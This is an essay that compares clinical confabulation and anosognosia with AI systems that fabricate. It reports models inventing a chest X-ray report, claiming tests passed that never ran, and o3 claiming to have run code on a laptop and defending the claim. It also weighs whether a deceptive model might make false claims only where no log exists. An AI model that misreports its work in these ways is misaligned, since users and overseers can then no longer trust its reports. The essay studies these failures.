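# Clinical research on confabulation and what it suggests about AI systems that fabricate

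## Confabulation, unawareness of deficit and AI systems built from several parts

Confabulation is making a false statement without intending to deceive and without noticing that the statement lacks a basis. Physicians have studied it in people with brain damage for well over a century, often together with anosognosia, which is unawareness or denial of one's own deficit. AI systems that combine several components can produce something similar when the component that writes the answer describes an image, a test result or a document that no other component supplied.

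*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who came to a stroke unit after collapsing at home. She walked into objects and was clearly blind. Her eyes looked healthy and her pupils reacted to light, but a brain scan showed fresh stroke damage on both sides of the occipital region, the area at the back of the brain that processes vision. Yet she maintained that she could see. When asked about the doctor's tie, she answered quickly but wrongly. At meals she felt for the cutlery and accepted help with eating, while still denying any trouble with her sight. Towards the end of her stay, she asked a nurse to light some candles because the room seemed dark.

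In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, to interpret a chest X-ray and point out anything abnormal, but they didn't attach an X-ray. GPT-5 returned a report in the layout that radiologists use, with detailed findings followed by an overall impression. It described a heart of normal size, clear lungs with no fluid around them, and no acute abnormality. A clinician who saw only the report would have had no reason to doubt that an X-ray existed.

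### Two clinical terms and their history

In the late nineteenth century, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff observed that many alcoholic patients with amnesia gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened. Physicians first called these accounts pseudo-reminiscences and soon afterwards confabulations (Schnider, 2003). *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a patient whom Kopelman treated in London. The man said he had been in hospital for two days, when he had been there for about ten weeks. He gave the year as 1976, when it was the early 2000s. He said he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had moved abroad, although his brother visited every week. He also said he had been working as an aircraft technician the year before, which had been true some thirty years earlier.

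That last error is typical. Schnider notes that confabulations nearly always contain pieces of real events, and that patients sometimes act on their confabulations. A dentist in hospital after a burst aneurysm, for example, kept leaving the building because he was convinced that patients were waiting at his clinic. Because the pieces are real, the stories tend to be plausible. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who needed admission, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had neurological problems too. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing and could hardly have spotted the error without knowing MG's actual circumstances.

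Medical definitions have usually linked confabulation to memory. StatPearls defines it as a false memory produced without intention to deceive, and notes the nickname "honest lying". Some of the older definitions that Schnider collects also require amnesia. By these definitions, the woman who gave the wrong answer about the tie did not confabulate, because she was misreporting the present, but clinicians who write about blindness still use the word for her. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes a wider usage that depends on how well a claim is grounded, regardless of its subject or who makes it. In the paper's clinical example, Henry, whose memory is impaired, correctly says that he has four children but says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how both can be true, he falsely replies that the children are adopted. The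 error about the marriage is a primary confabulation, and the adoption story, which defends it, is a secondary one.

Only the wider sense of confabulation can cover an AI model, and part of that definition fits loosely because it is unclear whether a model can fail to notice something as a patient can. GPT-5 reported findings from an X-ray, but there was no X-ray, and nothing in its answer indicated this. Its claim to have examined an image would be false even if the user's lungs were clear.

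Anosognosia has a separate history and is much older than its name. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) traces it to the Roman writer Seneca, who described a woman who had lost her sight, did not know it, and kept asking her keeper to take her out because the house was dark. The Austrian neuropsychiatrist Gabriel Anton gave the fullest early medical descriptions in the 1890s. *Gabriel Anton (1858–1933)* (Grzybowski and Żołnierz, 2021) identifies his three patients as Ursula M., whom brain damage had blinded, and Johann F. and Juliane H., whom it had deafened. None of them was aware of the loss. Anton wrote that such patients were "seelenblind", or mentally blind, to their own defects, and that their state of mind was hard to imagine. Anton syndrome, named after him, is anosognosia for blindness caused by brain damage. Patients with it often describe things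 they have not seen.

The general term dates from 11 June 1914, when the neurologist Joseph Babinski described two women with left-sided paralysis to the Société de Neurologie in Paris. Viader's *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?* quotes him as saying that the patients did not know, or appeared not to know, that they were paralysed. He included "appeared not to know" because he had not settled whether the ignorance was real or feigned. He proposed the term "anosognosie" for this state, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". Langer and Bogousslavsky report that he eventually decided the ignorance was genuine, and that he left out patients with marked mental decline so that general confusion could not explain what he had seen. In the same talk he coined "anosodiaphorie" (anosodiaphoria in English) for patients who knew of their paralysis but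 treated it as unimportant.

Neurologists have since applied the term anosognosia to unawareness of many other deficits, including partial loss of the visual field, language disorders and memory loss. According to the review *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, patients with severe anosognosia for paralysis do not acknowledge the problem even when an examiner demonstrates it, for instance by asking them to clap, and some claim to have made movements that did not occur. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, notes that a patient with several disabilities may be unaware of one and fully aware of the rest, which counts against the idea that such patients are just generally confused.

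Losing a function does not by itself make a person unaware of the loss. In *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021) point out that most people with cortical blindness know they are blind. Their patient, a 39-year-old man, was unaware of his blindness. He tripped over the furniture at home, told his wife the place was a mess, and asked for the keys to his truck. He had extensive damage to the right frontal and parietal lobes as well as to the visual areas, and the researchers suspect that his denial required both injuries.

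Ferreira, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, describe a man of 61 who, five days after admission for a brain haemorrhage, could give his name, the hospital and the month, and could follow simple commands. He said that he could see, but when shown a pair of scissors he reported a white coat, and when staff corrected him about a watch he insisted that he had named it properly. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that doctors should assess awareness of vision separately from vision itself. It is also worth testing how accurately an AI model reads images separately from whether its answers disclose that an image is missing, because a model that does well on the first test may not do well on the second.

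### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. At its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers run enormous quantities of writing through the network and adjust the settings until it gives high probability to whatever actually comes next in each passage. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of one. In symbols, the network computes

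P(next token | text so far).

To produce an answer, the surrounding software runs the function on the user's request, picks a token according to the resulting probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. It repeats these steps on the longer text until the answer is complete. Further training turns a program that only continues documents into one that replies helpfully to requests.

This procedure contains no step at which the program must consult a source. Unless another component adds material to the text, the network has only the request and the regularities that training left in its settings. It can always produce more text, because the function gives a probability to every possible next token for any text. In medical writing, a request to interpret a chest X-ray tends to precede a radiology report, so a radiology report is a likely continuation whether or not there is an X-ray. Developers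 can train a model to reply that no image has arrived, and models sometimes do, but the training has to make that reply more probable than the report. Asadi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for what they observed, but only as a hypothesis, because they did not trace the mechanism inside the models.

### Three kinds of composite system

Much of the AI software now in use is a composite AI system, in which one component writes the answer from what others supply. The reporting component produces the words the user reads, and in the systems described below it is a language model. A supplying component is any part whose output the reporting component needs, and it may be weak, broken or absent. In the woman at the stroke unit, the rough counterparts would be the brain areas that produce speech and the areas that process vision. Maddula and colleagues credit Anton with the suggestion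 that damage disconnects the two, though there are several competing explanations.

**An image encoder feeding a language model.** A language model works on sequences of tokens, and a photograph is a grid of coloured dots. The image encoder is a separate network that converts the photograph into a series of numerical vectors, which the software places in the sequence alongside the words of the question. The calculation becomes

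P(next token | text so far, image vectors).

Developers commonly build such systems on a language model already trained on text, so the reporting component could produce a convincing radiology report before anyone connected an encoder to it.

Suppose that an upload fails, or that a program passing the request from one service to another leaves the file out. The image vectors drop out of the expression, leaving the ordinary calculation for text, which runs normally without crashing. Unless the surrounding software checks for the file, the only sign of trouble is a mismatch between a question that mentions an image and a sequence that contains none, and the reporting component may or may not produce an answer that reflects this mismatch. GPT-5's chest X-ray is an example of the encoder having nothing to encode. Encoders can also fail partially. A blurred scan still yields vectors, but they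 carry little of the information needed to answer the question. This is harder to catch than a missing file because a file did arrive.

**A language model calling tools through surrounding software.** A language model cannot search the web, open a file or run a program on its own, so developers wrap it in conventional software that can. The model's instructions list the available tools and the format for requesting them. When the model outputs a request in that format, the software pauses the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. The tool is the supplying component, and its output reaches the model only as more text.

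A programmer might ask such a system to fix a bug and confirm that the tests pass. If all goes well, the model writes a request to run the tests, and the software runs them and adds the results to the text before the model writes its summary. But the model may get the format of the request slightly wrong, so that the software treats it as prose and runs nothing. The test program may crash and return an empty result, which can look the same as a run with no errors. Or the model may skip the request and write "all tests pass", which is how summaries of bug fixes usually end. In all three cases, the programmer may read that all tests pass. This resembles the paralysed patient who reports a movement that never took place, except that the software usually keeps a log of which tools ran, so anyone who opens it can check whether the tests did.

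*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) describes an arrangement that is increasingly common in commercial products. A controller splits a large request into pieces, gives each piece to a worker agent (a language model that works through an assigned task, often with its own tools), and merges the results into one report. The user usually does not see the division, and the report reads as though one competent reader had gone through everything.

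One of Fukui's test documents is a licensing and development agreement in which one section caps an indemnity at 200% and a distant section undoes that protection by exempting data breaches from any cap. Fukui's software divided each document among five workers, told none of them that the others existed, and never gave any agent the whole document. The workers who read these two sections may each find a properly drafted clause and accurately report that their section is in order. The merged report can then describe the agreement as sound.

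It is hard to say which supplying component failed here, because each completed its task. The two sections needed to be read together, and no part of the system could do that. A log would not help much, because it would show five completed tasks.

In each of these systems, the reporting component keeps working normally even when the information it needs does not arrive, so a fluent answer is no evidence that the information arrived. The comparison with patients therefore raises the practical question of how such a failure could come to be reported. At a minimum, the failure has to leave a trace, the trace has to reach the component that writes the report, and the wording has to depend on it. In the divided contract, there may be no trace. When a test program crashes, there may be one in a log that the model never receives. The case of the woman at the stroke unit is more puzzling, because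 she felt for her cutlery as a blind person would but kept telling the staff that she could see.

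## How confabulation differs from hallucination, lying and guessing

Suppose a doctor who isn't wearing a tie asks a blind patient what colour his tie is, and she says blue. Her answer could be a hallucination, a lie, a guess or a confabulation, depending on what she perceives, believes and intends.

| | What she perceives | What she believes | What she intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A blue tie | Usually, that the tie is there | To report what she sees |
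| Lie | Nothing | That she cannot see | To make the doctor think she can |
| Guess | Nothing | That blue is likely but may be wrong | To give her best answer |
| Confabulation | Nothing | That the tie is blue | To tell the truth |

The philosopher William Hirstein gives a stricter definition in *What is confabulation?* (2009). On his account, a person confabulates when she claims something she confidently believes, but the thought is ill-grounded and she does not know this, though she ought to. A liar does not believe the claim, and someone who guesses knows that the thought is ill-grounded. A hallucination is an experience and need not lead to any claim, since a person may hallucinate a tie, realise that it cannot be there and say nothing.

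Hirstein's criteria for confabulation do not require the claim to be false. If a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome names the wrong weekday four times and then correctly says that it is Tuesday, Hirstein thinks we may still want to call the answer a confabulation. The patient gave the correct day but mistakenly believes that he knows it.

The condition that the speaker ought to know is the hardest to apply to AI. Hirstein explains that a patient ought to know because a healthy brain's checking processes would have stopped the claim. A language model has no healthy state to compare it with. If its developers never built a check for missing files, nothing has broken when the model describes a missing file. In that case, "ought to know" can only mean that users are entitled to expect such a check.

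Hirstein reports a consensus among researchers that patients who confabulate are not lying, even though they have an obvious motive, since a good story would make them look well. Perhaps the best evidence that they are sincere is that some act on what they say, even when it does them no good.

### Types of confabulation in patients

In a 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease, Kopelman distinguished provoked from spontaneous confabulation. A provoked confabulation is a fairly brief wrong answer to a direct question or a memory test. A spontaneous confabulation is unprompted and tends to be confident and elaborate. Kopelman's patient who thought it was 1976 did something like both. When asked about Marilyn Monroe's father, which people normally answer with "I don't know", he said the father had been a chauffeur. After giving a wrong answer about the length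 of his hospital stay, he went on, unprompted, to talk about earlier "projects" that had brought him there and about sorting and weighing chickens.

Healthy people make provoked errors too. Remembering is partly reconstruction, and Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation: Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry* explains that this can go wrong when the memory is weak, for instance after a long interval. The article adds that many researchers still use Kopelman's two types, while others deny that the types are distinct.

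"Provoked" is a difficult term because it can cover both a stray word in a memory test and a long false story told in reply to a question. Schnider later proposed four forms of confabulation. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) looked for all four in 29 patients with amnesia.

Intrusions are words that someone wrongly adds when recalling a list. Healthy people add about one over the whole test, but a 58-year-old man whose brain had been deprived of oxygen added 20.

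Momentary confabulations are false recollections that come out in conversation, usually in answer to a question. Clinicians report this form most often, and the chauffeur is an example.

In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients also act on their false ideas, and they are disoriented. Ten of the 29 patients met this description. Five of them kept trying to leave the unit to go to work. Another man believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who were both alive and visited him regularly. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a young lawyer with an inflamed brain who searched desperately for her files because she was sure a court was expecting her.

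Fantastic confabulations are stories that conflict with ordinary ideas of what is possible. For weeks, a 34-year-old man told staff about his missions as a spy. He said that a helicopter had landed in his garden the day before and that armed soldiers had got out and tried to kill him. Stories like this are easy to catch, unlike commonplace ones. Patients tell both kinds equally often, according to *Confabulation*, a 1995 chapter by the psychologist Morris Moscovitch.

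These forms differ in more than severity. The man who added 20 words scored in the normal range for orientation and did not act on false ideas. A 57-year-old man with Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome added no words but was disoriented and acted on his confabulations. Across the whole group, Nahum and colleagues found that intrusions were unrelated to the other forms. The study provides much less evidence about fantastic confabulation, because only the man with the helicopter story showed it.

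Most of the AI examples resemble momentary confabulation. GPT-5, for example, described an X-ray because someone had asked for a description. A chatbot that only writes text has little opportunity to act on its false claims, but a model with tools can do so, such as by trying to open a report that it never wrote. That would be closer to the behavior of the patients who set off for work.

### The dispute over the word for AI

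Most people call a false statement by an AI system a hallucination. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, objected that hallucinations are sensory experiences, which language models do not have. They preferred "confabulation" but conceded that the word is less familiar and less vivid.

Their case against "hallucination" is stronger than their case for "confabulation". They saw it as an advantage that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness, but the word still implies a speaker who fails to notice an error, and a program may be unable to notice errors at all. They also compared language models to the left half of a brain working without the right, with human overseers filling the role of the right half. They offered this analogy without measurements, when chatbots worked mainly with text.

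*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* (2026) rejects both words, along with "bullshit", the philosophers' term for talk produced without regard for truth. It argues that each word presupposes an ability to perceive, believe or intend, and that models have none of these abilities. This is a fair warning against taking the words literally, but engineers still need a name for a fluent statement that has no basis and gives no sign of lacking one. They can check for such statements without deciding whether a model has beliefs, provided that "does not notice" means only that nothing in the system's output or later behaviour reflects the missing basis.

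The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts the word "confabulation" but thinks memory disorders are the wrong model for it. In *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"*, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude that he published on his blog, Harnad (2025) points instead to two delusions, Capgras syndrome, in which patients believe an impostor has replaced someone they know well, and Cotard syndrome, in which they may believe they are dead. Hirstein describes a popular explanation of Capgras syndrome, in which the patient recognises his father's face but no longer gets the usual feeling of familiarity, and the belief in an impostor accounts for the missing feeling. When an examiner asks why anyone would impersonate the father, a patient may suggest that the father is paying the impostor.

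Harnad's objection has some force for composite systems. GPT-5 never received an X-ray, so it could not have forgotten one. Memory is a better comparison when a model answers a trivia question from what it learned in training. But Capgras syndrome is an imperfect comparison too. On the popular explanation, the patient's story accounts for a strange experience, whereas a missing file may not give a language model anything to explain. The resemblance is closer when someone challenges the model and it has to reconcile its claim with contrary evidence.

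Even then, Harnad sees a difference between patients, who feel the contradiction and can become aggressive when confronted, and Claude, which feels nothing and has been trained to apologise at once. He adds that nobody knows the mechanism behind confabulation or anosognosia. If he is right, choosing a better clinical comparison will not by itself explain why models fabricate.

AI researchers have given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) reserves the word for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices. For example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the word for wrong answers that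 persist whatever the seed or the prompt, so no error can meet both definitions. Clinicians use neither test, so a "confabulation rate" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

### An attempt to measure the clinical types

*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, follows the clinical research more closely, turning the features that Kopelman described into three measurements.

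The first stands in for how confidently the model delivers its answer. It uses the entropy of each token,

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where p(t) is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token t. Entropy is low when one token is far more probable than the rest, and high when many are about equally probable. The second measurement, an elaboration ratio, stands in for the amount of story around the answer. The third is the gap between the confidence that the model reports and its actual confidence, which stands in for failed self-monitoring. Together they sort answers into a profile with six categories.

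The study applied this to 200 outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and the study compared its behaviour with this feature on and off.

With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but it confabulated on 66%. The study classed 29% of the answers as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. Accuracy alone would show an improvement of 14 points, but the model also went from declining most questions to answering most of them wrongly.

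Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large. If half of the generations came from each condition, the 66% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and the refusals fell from 69% to none. The sorting into types is shakier. The study checked it against 50 examples that people had labelled by hand, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

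The kappa was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the 50 examples average only about eight for each of the six categories, and the margin of error is roughly 0.15 either way.

The study also calls wrong answers "spontaneous" when they are confident and elaborate, although every answer was a reply to a trivia question, so every confabulation was provoked in the ordinary sense of the word. Confidence and elaboration may well accompany unprompted confabulation in patients, but they are not the same thing as speaking without a prompt. Turning on reasoning also makes a model write more, which could raise a measure of elaboration for reasons unrelated to confabulation.

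Reasoning also does not have the same effect on all models. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asked models questions about videos, including some that the videos could not answer. Reasoning made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash better at declining the unanswerable ones, by 4 to 13 percentage points. Reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning hardly changed its overall calibration score (0.199 against 0.197), although the share of its confabulations that rested on invented observations rose from 87% to 96%. The ICML study therefore shows that reasoning made one very small model fabricate answers where it had previously refused, and that such a change can occur without showing up in an accuracy score. It does not show how common the change is, or that Kopelman's types are real divisions in how models behave.

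### A hard case: the laptop that o3 said it used

In April 2025 Transluce, a research lab that investigates AI systems, reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, claimed to have run code on its own laptop. The model had no laptop, but it defended the claim when challenged.

One could read this as confabulation. The model made a baseless claim, gave no indication that it was baseless, and defended it much as Henry, the patient with memory loss, explained his four children by saying they were adopted.

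The chatbot's claim could also have been deception. A user who thinks that someone has run the code is more likely to trust the result, and training that rewards answers for looking successful could encourage such claims. As a lie, though, it was unconvincing, because hardly anyone who knows what a chatbot is would believe that it owns a laptop.

A third possibility is improvised role-play. Programmers often write that they ran something on their own machine, and a model that has learned from their writing may make the same claim. The released o3 also told people that it had spent an afternoon or a weekend reading documents it had processed in seconds, and it is hard to see what a liar would gain from saying so.

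A speaker's defence of a false claim does little to show whether they are confabulating, lying or acting, because a confabulating patient defends a false story, a liar keeps up the lie, and an actor stays in character.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, hold that a chatbot is always playing some character, so they would not treat role-play as a rival explanation. The chatbot may play an honest character who has the wrong information, or a dishonest one, or it may make things up. They suggest telling these apart by generating the answer many times. If o3 mentioned a laptop in one run and a rented server in the next, it would be making things up. If it always described the same laptop, the answer would be closer to an honest mistake or a deliberate deception.

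To tell those two apart, Shanahan and colleagues suggest changing what the listener knows. They imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage, so the dealer has to tell each a different lie. A similar test could tell o3 in some users' sessions, but not in others, that a complete log of its tool use is available. If o3 dropped its claim about the laptop only when the log could expose it, deception would become a much more likely explanation.

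*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes learned habit as a possibility between deception and innocent error. Its example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be planning to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, o3 could have picked up a habit of claiming to have checked its work, without planning to make a particular user believe it.

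A simple way to test whether a model is role-playing is to ask it to stop. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda tried this with prompts from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). *The MASK Benchmark* sets out to measure honesty separately from accuracy, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. One prompt casts the model as a guard at a secret facility who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, beginning with the guard snapping to attention. When it was told after prompts like this that it could stop role-playing, and was asked about itself, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. This makes it doubtful that the model had been trying to deceive anyone.

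The test does not always give such a clear result. When the same researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself. This matters for the o3 case, where an obvious check would be to ask the model in a fresh conversation whether it has a laptop. If it said no, that would not necessarily mean the earlier claim was a lie, because the model may have treated something different as true in the earlier conversation.

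The model's written reasoning could help identify deception. A line such as "I can't run this, but I'll say that I did" would be strong evidence of it. The lack of such a line proves less, because Smith, Chughtai and Nanda warn that written reasoning is not always a faithful record of what produced the answer. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes fabrication with no apparent concealment. When users described something they had lived through and invited a reasoning model to share a similar experience, it invented a life story for itself on about 40% of turns. The inventions appeared about as often in its reasoning (39%) as in its replies (36%). They were nearly absent in conversations without such an invitation, and an instruction could remove them. The paper still calls them deception, because the user is sharing something real, but the way the claims are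 produced looks more like improvisation in response to a prompt.

One of Schnider's patients, the lawyer who believed that a court was waiting for her, went looking for her files. Testers could check for similar behavior in o3 by giving it a task that depends on the results supposedly stored on its laptop and seeing whether it tries to retrieve them. If it tried and then reported that it had failed, it would be acting on its claim, much as the lawyer did. If it found another way to do the task without saying so, that would suggest that some part of the process had detected that the results did not exist.

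Researchers could also train a model to admit when it has broken instructions or taken shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for doing this. If a model trained this way on other tasks also admitted that it had never run the code, it had the information needed for an honest answer by the time it made the admission. The admission would not prove that it had lied, because it might have worked this out only when asked, by rereading its own output.

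On the evidence so far, the laptop claim looks most like improvisation, which the model then defended with further confabulation. But a trained habit of claiming to have checked would produce much the same words, and the exchange alone doesn't rule out deception. A log of the tools that ran would expose the false claim in all three cases, but the remedy depends on which explanation is right. An instruction might be enough to stop improvised claims, as it was for the invented life stories. A strategically deceptive model could respond to the same instruction by making such claims only where nobody keeps a log.

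## Why some patients fabricate memories or deny a disability

A deficit alone does not explain why a patient gives a false answer, because someone who cannot remember yesterday, or cannot see the doctor, could say so. Many patients with amnesia do, as do most people with cortical blindness, and AI models sometimes reply that no image has arrived. Researchers disagree about what else must go wrong before a person makes up an answer.

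Some patients stop making false claims even though the deficit remains. Kopelman describes a 47-year-old receptionist with Korsakoff's syndrome who confabulated profusely when she entered hospital. She stopped within about a month, but her memory did not recover. After three months without alcohol, she had an IQ of 115 but scored below 50 on a memory index with an average of 100.

Patients can also deny blindness. Kwong Yew, Abdul halim and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*, describe a man of 57 who had two strokes, five years apart, that damaged the visual areas on both sides of his brain. The first left him able to perceive only light, and he did not deny his loss. Over the following months he recovered enough sight to read with glasses. After the second stroke he could make out a moving hand, slightly more than he could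 see after the first, yet he said he could see. He couldn't name objects, and he blamed his unsteady walking on weakness. A week later he could still see only hand movements, but he no longer denied his loss.

### Five explanations of false memories

According to the traditional gap-filling account, patients invent answers to avoid the embarrassment of having none. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a test of this account. Examiners ask questions that healthy people would normally answer with "I don't know", such as what they did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975. If this account is right, confabulating patients should invent answers to these questions. In several studies, they instead said that they didn't know, as healthy people and other amnesic patients did.

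This is strong evidence against a general habit of filling gaps, but weaker evidence against embarrassment as a motive. Nobody expects a person to remember an ordinary day from years ago, so forgetting it isn't embarrassing. A patient who wanted to avoid embarrassment might admit to forgetting that day and still invent an account of yesterday. The finding also has exceptions. Kopelman's patient who thought it was 1976 and AB, a woman Kopelman had studied earlier, both gave an unusual number of false answers to "don't know" questions about their own pasts.

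Embarrassment poorly explains why some patients act on their confabulations. Schnider describes a retired psychiatrist, hospitalized after a burst aneurysm, who repeatedly left therapy sessions because she was convinced she worked at the hospital and had patients to see. No awkward question had prompted her to leave. Schnider accepts that gap-filling accounts for some of the false answers patients give in conversation, but found no link between gap-filling and either disorientation or acting on confabulations.

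*Stranger than Fiction* gives a version of the account that does not rely on embarrassment. On this view, Henry, the patient who said his children were adopted, fills the gaps in his past with hypotheses that are plausible given what he still knows. This fits the adoption story well, but it doesn't explain why he mistakes a hypothesis for a memory, which the other accounts try to explain.

One explanation is that confabulation results from amnesia combined with a failure of executive functions, which people use to plan, switch between tasks and suppress unsuitable responses. These functions depend heavily on the frontal lobes, where many confabulating patients have damage, and some patients have stopped confabulating as their executive functions recovered. But when Schnider's group compared patients who acted on their confabulations with equally amnesic patients who did not confabulate, both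 did about equally well on executive tests. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite further studies in which patients confabulated without executive problems, or had executive problems without confabulating.

The account is also imprecise, because executive function covers several abilities. Kopelman's patient did very badly at listing words that begin with a given letter and at sorting cards by a changing rule, but he scored in the lower part of the normal range on two other executive tests. Researchers who blame executive failure in general can count him as a supporting case whichever tests they emphasise.

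The psychologist Morris Moscovitch and his colleagues propose more specifically that the fault lies in strategic retrieval, in which people deliberately search their memory and check what they find against other things they know. A question can also bring a memory to mind automatically, by association. If brain damage disrupts the search and the check, the patient accepts whatever comes to mind first. Kopelman's patient said he had taken his girlfriend to his parents' house at Christmas, which had been true long before. A mention of Christmas might well bring back that visit. A healthy man would then remember that he had since married and separated, and would reject the memory as an answer about the recent past.

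This explains why confabulations are usually plausible and contain pieces of real events. The evidence that a failed check causes them is less clear. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a study of a related ability, distinguishing memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. A confabulating patient was impaired, but patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate were equally impaired.

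Dalla Barba and La Corte also raise a conceptual objection, that monitoring theories treat the frontal lobe as a homunculus, a little person inside the head who already knows which memories are true and passes only those to consciousness. This seems only partly fair. Comparing a remembered visit with a known date of separation requires no inner person, any more than a spell-checker does. But a monitoring theory does have to specify which pieces of information the brain compares, rather than just say that it checks whether a memory is true.

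In Schnider's own theory, reality filtering, the failure happens earlier, before a person could deliberately check anything. The theory is that the brain sorts memories by whether they concern the present, and that patients who act on their confabulations have lost the signal that marks a memory as not about the present.

In the main test, participants see a long series of pictures, some more than once, and say whether they have already seen each one in the series. They then see the same pictures in a different order and must say "yes" only to repeats within this second series. A feeling of familiarity is enough to answer correctly the first time, but every picture feels familiar the second time, so participants have to separate what they saw just now from what they saw earlier.

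Healthy people find this easy. In the version of the test used in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016), 19 healthy adults correctly said "no" over 96% of the time when a picture first appeared in the second series. Amnesic patients who do not confabulate perform about as well in the second series as in the first, but patients who act on their confabulations make many more false "yes" responses in the second, even after a break of half an hour or an hour. Schnider reports that patients with a larger increase were more disoriented, and that each patient's recovery on the test predicted when their confabulations would stop.

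Recordings of electrical activity in healthy brains suggest that the sorting happens early. The response to these familiar but not yet repeated pictures differs from that to all the others after 200 to 300 milliseconds. The signals Schnider associates with recognising a picture come later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds.

Schnider traces the filter to the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, and to a very old form of learning called extinction, in which an animal stops expecting a reward that no longer comes. The retired psychiatrist, for example, went on expecting patients who never appeared. To test the link, Schnider's group asked amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the correct face as well as the others did, but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face. Drugs provide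 some evidence too. Healthy people took a hard version of the picture test, and they made more false "yes" responses after L-DOPA, which the body turns into the signalling chemical dopamine, than after a drug that blocks dopamine.

This account has the best experimental support of the five but the narrowest scope. Schnider offers it only for confabulations that come from confusing reality, and most patients who give false answers in conversation filter normally. It also doesn't explain why only a minority of people with the typical orbitofrontal damage develop lasting confusion, or how nearly all of them eventually recover. The test can also give misleading results. One patient was so suspicious of the second series that he denied seeing any repeats. The usual pattern of errors appeared only when he retook the test after learning that correct "yes" responses would count too.

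Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that a brain could verify a memory such as "last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in 200 to 300 milliseconds. Schnider claims only that the brain sorts the memory as current or not before the person recognises its content. This avoids the objection but raises the harder question of what marks the dinner as past before the brain has identified it as a dinner. Schnider lists what makes a real-life memory current as an open problem. Dalla Barba and La Corte's other objection, that pictures seen minutes apart may reveal little about events years apart, also seems reasonable.

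They propose instead that confabulation comes from a disturbed consciousness of time. They distinguish temporal consciousness, which people use to remember their own past, orient themselves in the present and anticipate their own future, from knowing consciousness, which deals with impersonal facts. They argue that only temporal consciousness malfunctions in confabulating patients.

A patient called TA, whom a burst aneurysm had left with lasting amnesia, fits this closely. In *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation*, La Corte, George and colleagues (2011) found that he confabulated about events in his own life, the date, where he was, and his personal future. He did not confabulate about general knowledge, and he could make sensible predictions about the impersonal future (a typical question is what medical breakthrough is likely in the next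 ten years).

So TA had neither a general tendency to make things up nor a general difficulty with the future. But his case doesn't decide between the theories, because his memory for personal events was badly damaged and his general knowledge was not. Any failure to check or filter memories would therefore mostly affect his answers about himself. Other patients don't show the same division. AB also confabulated about general knowledge, although she had cancer, which Kopelman thinks helped make her confabulation severe and persistent.

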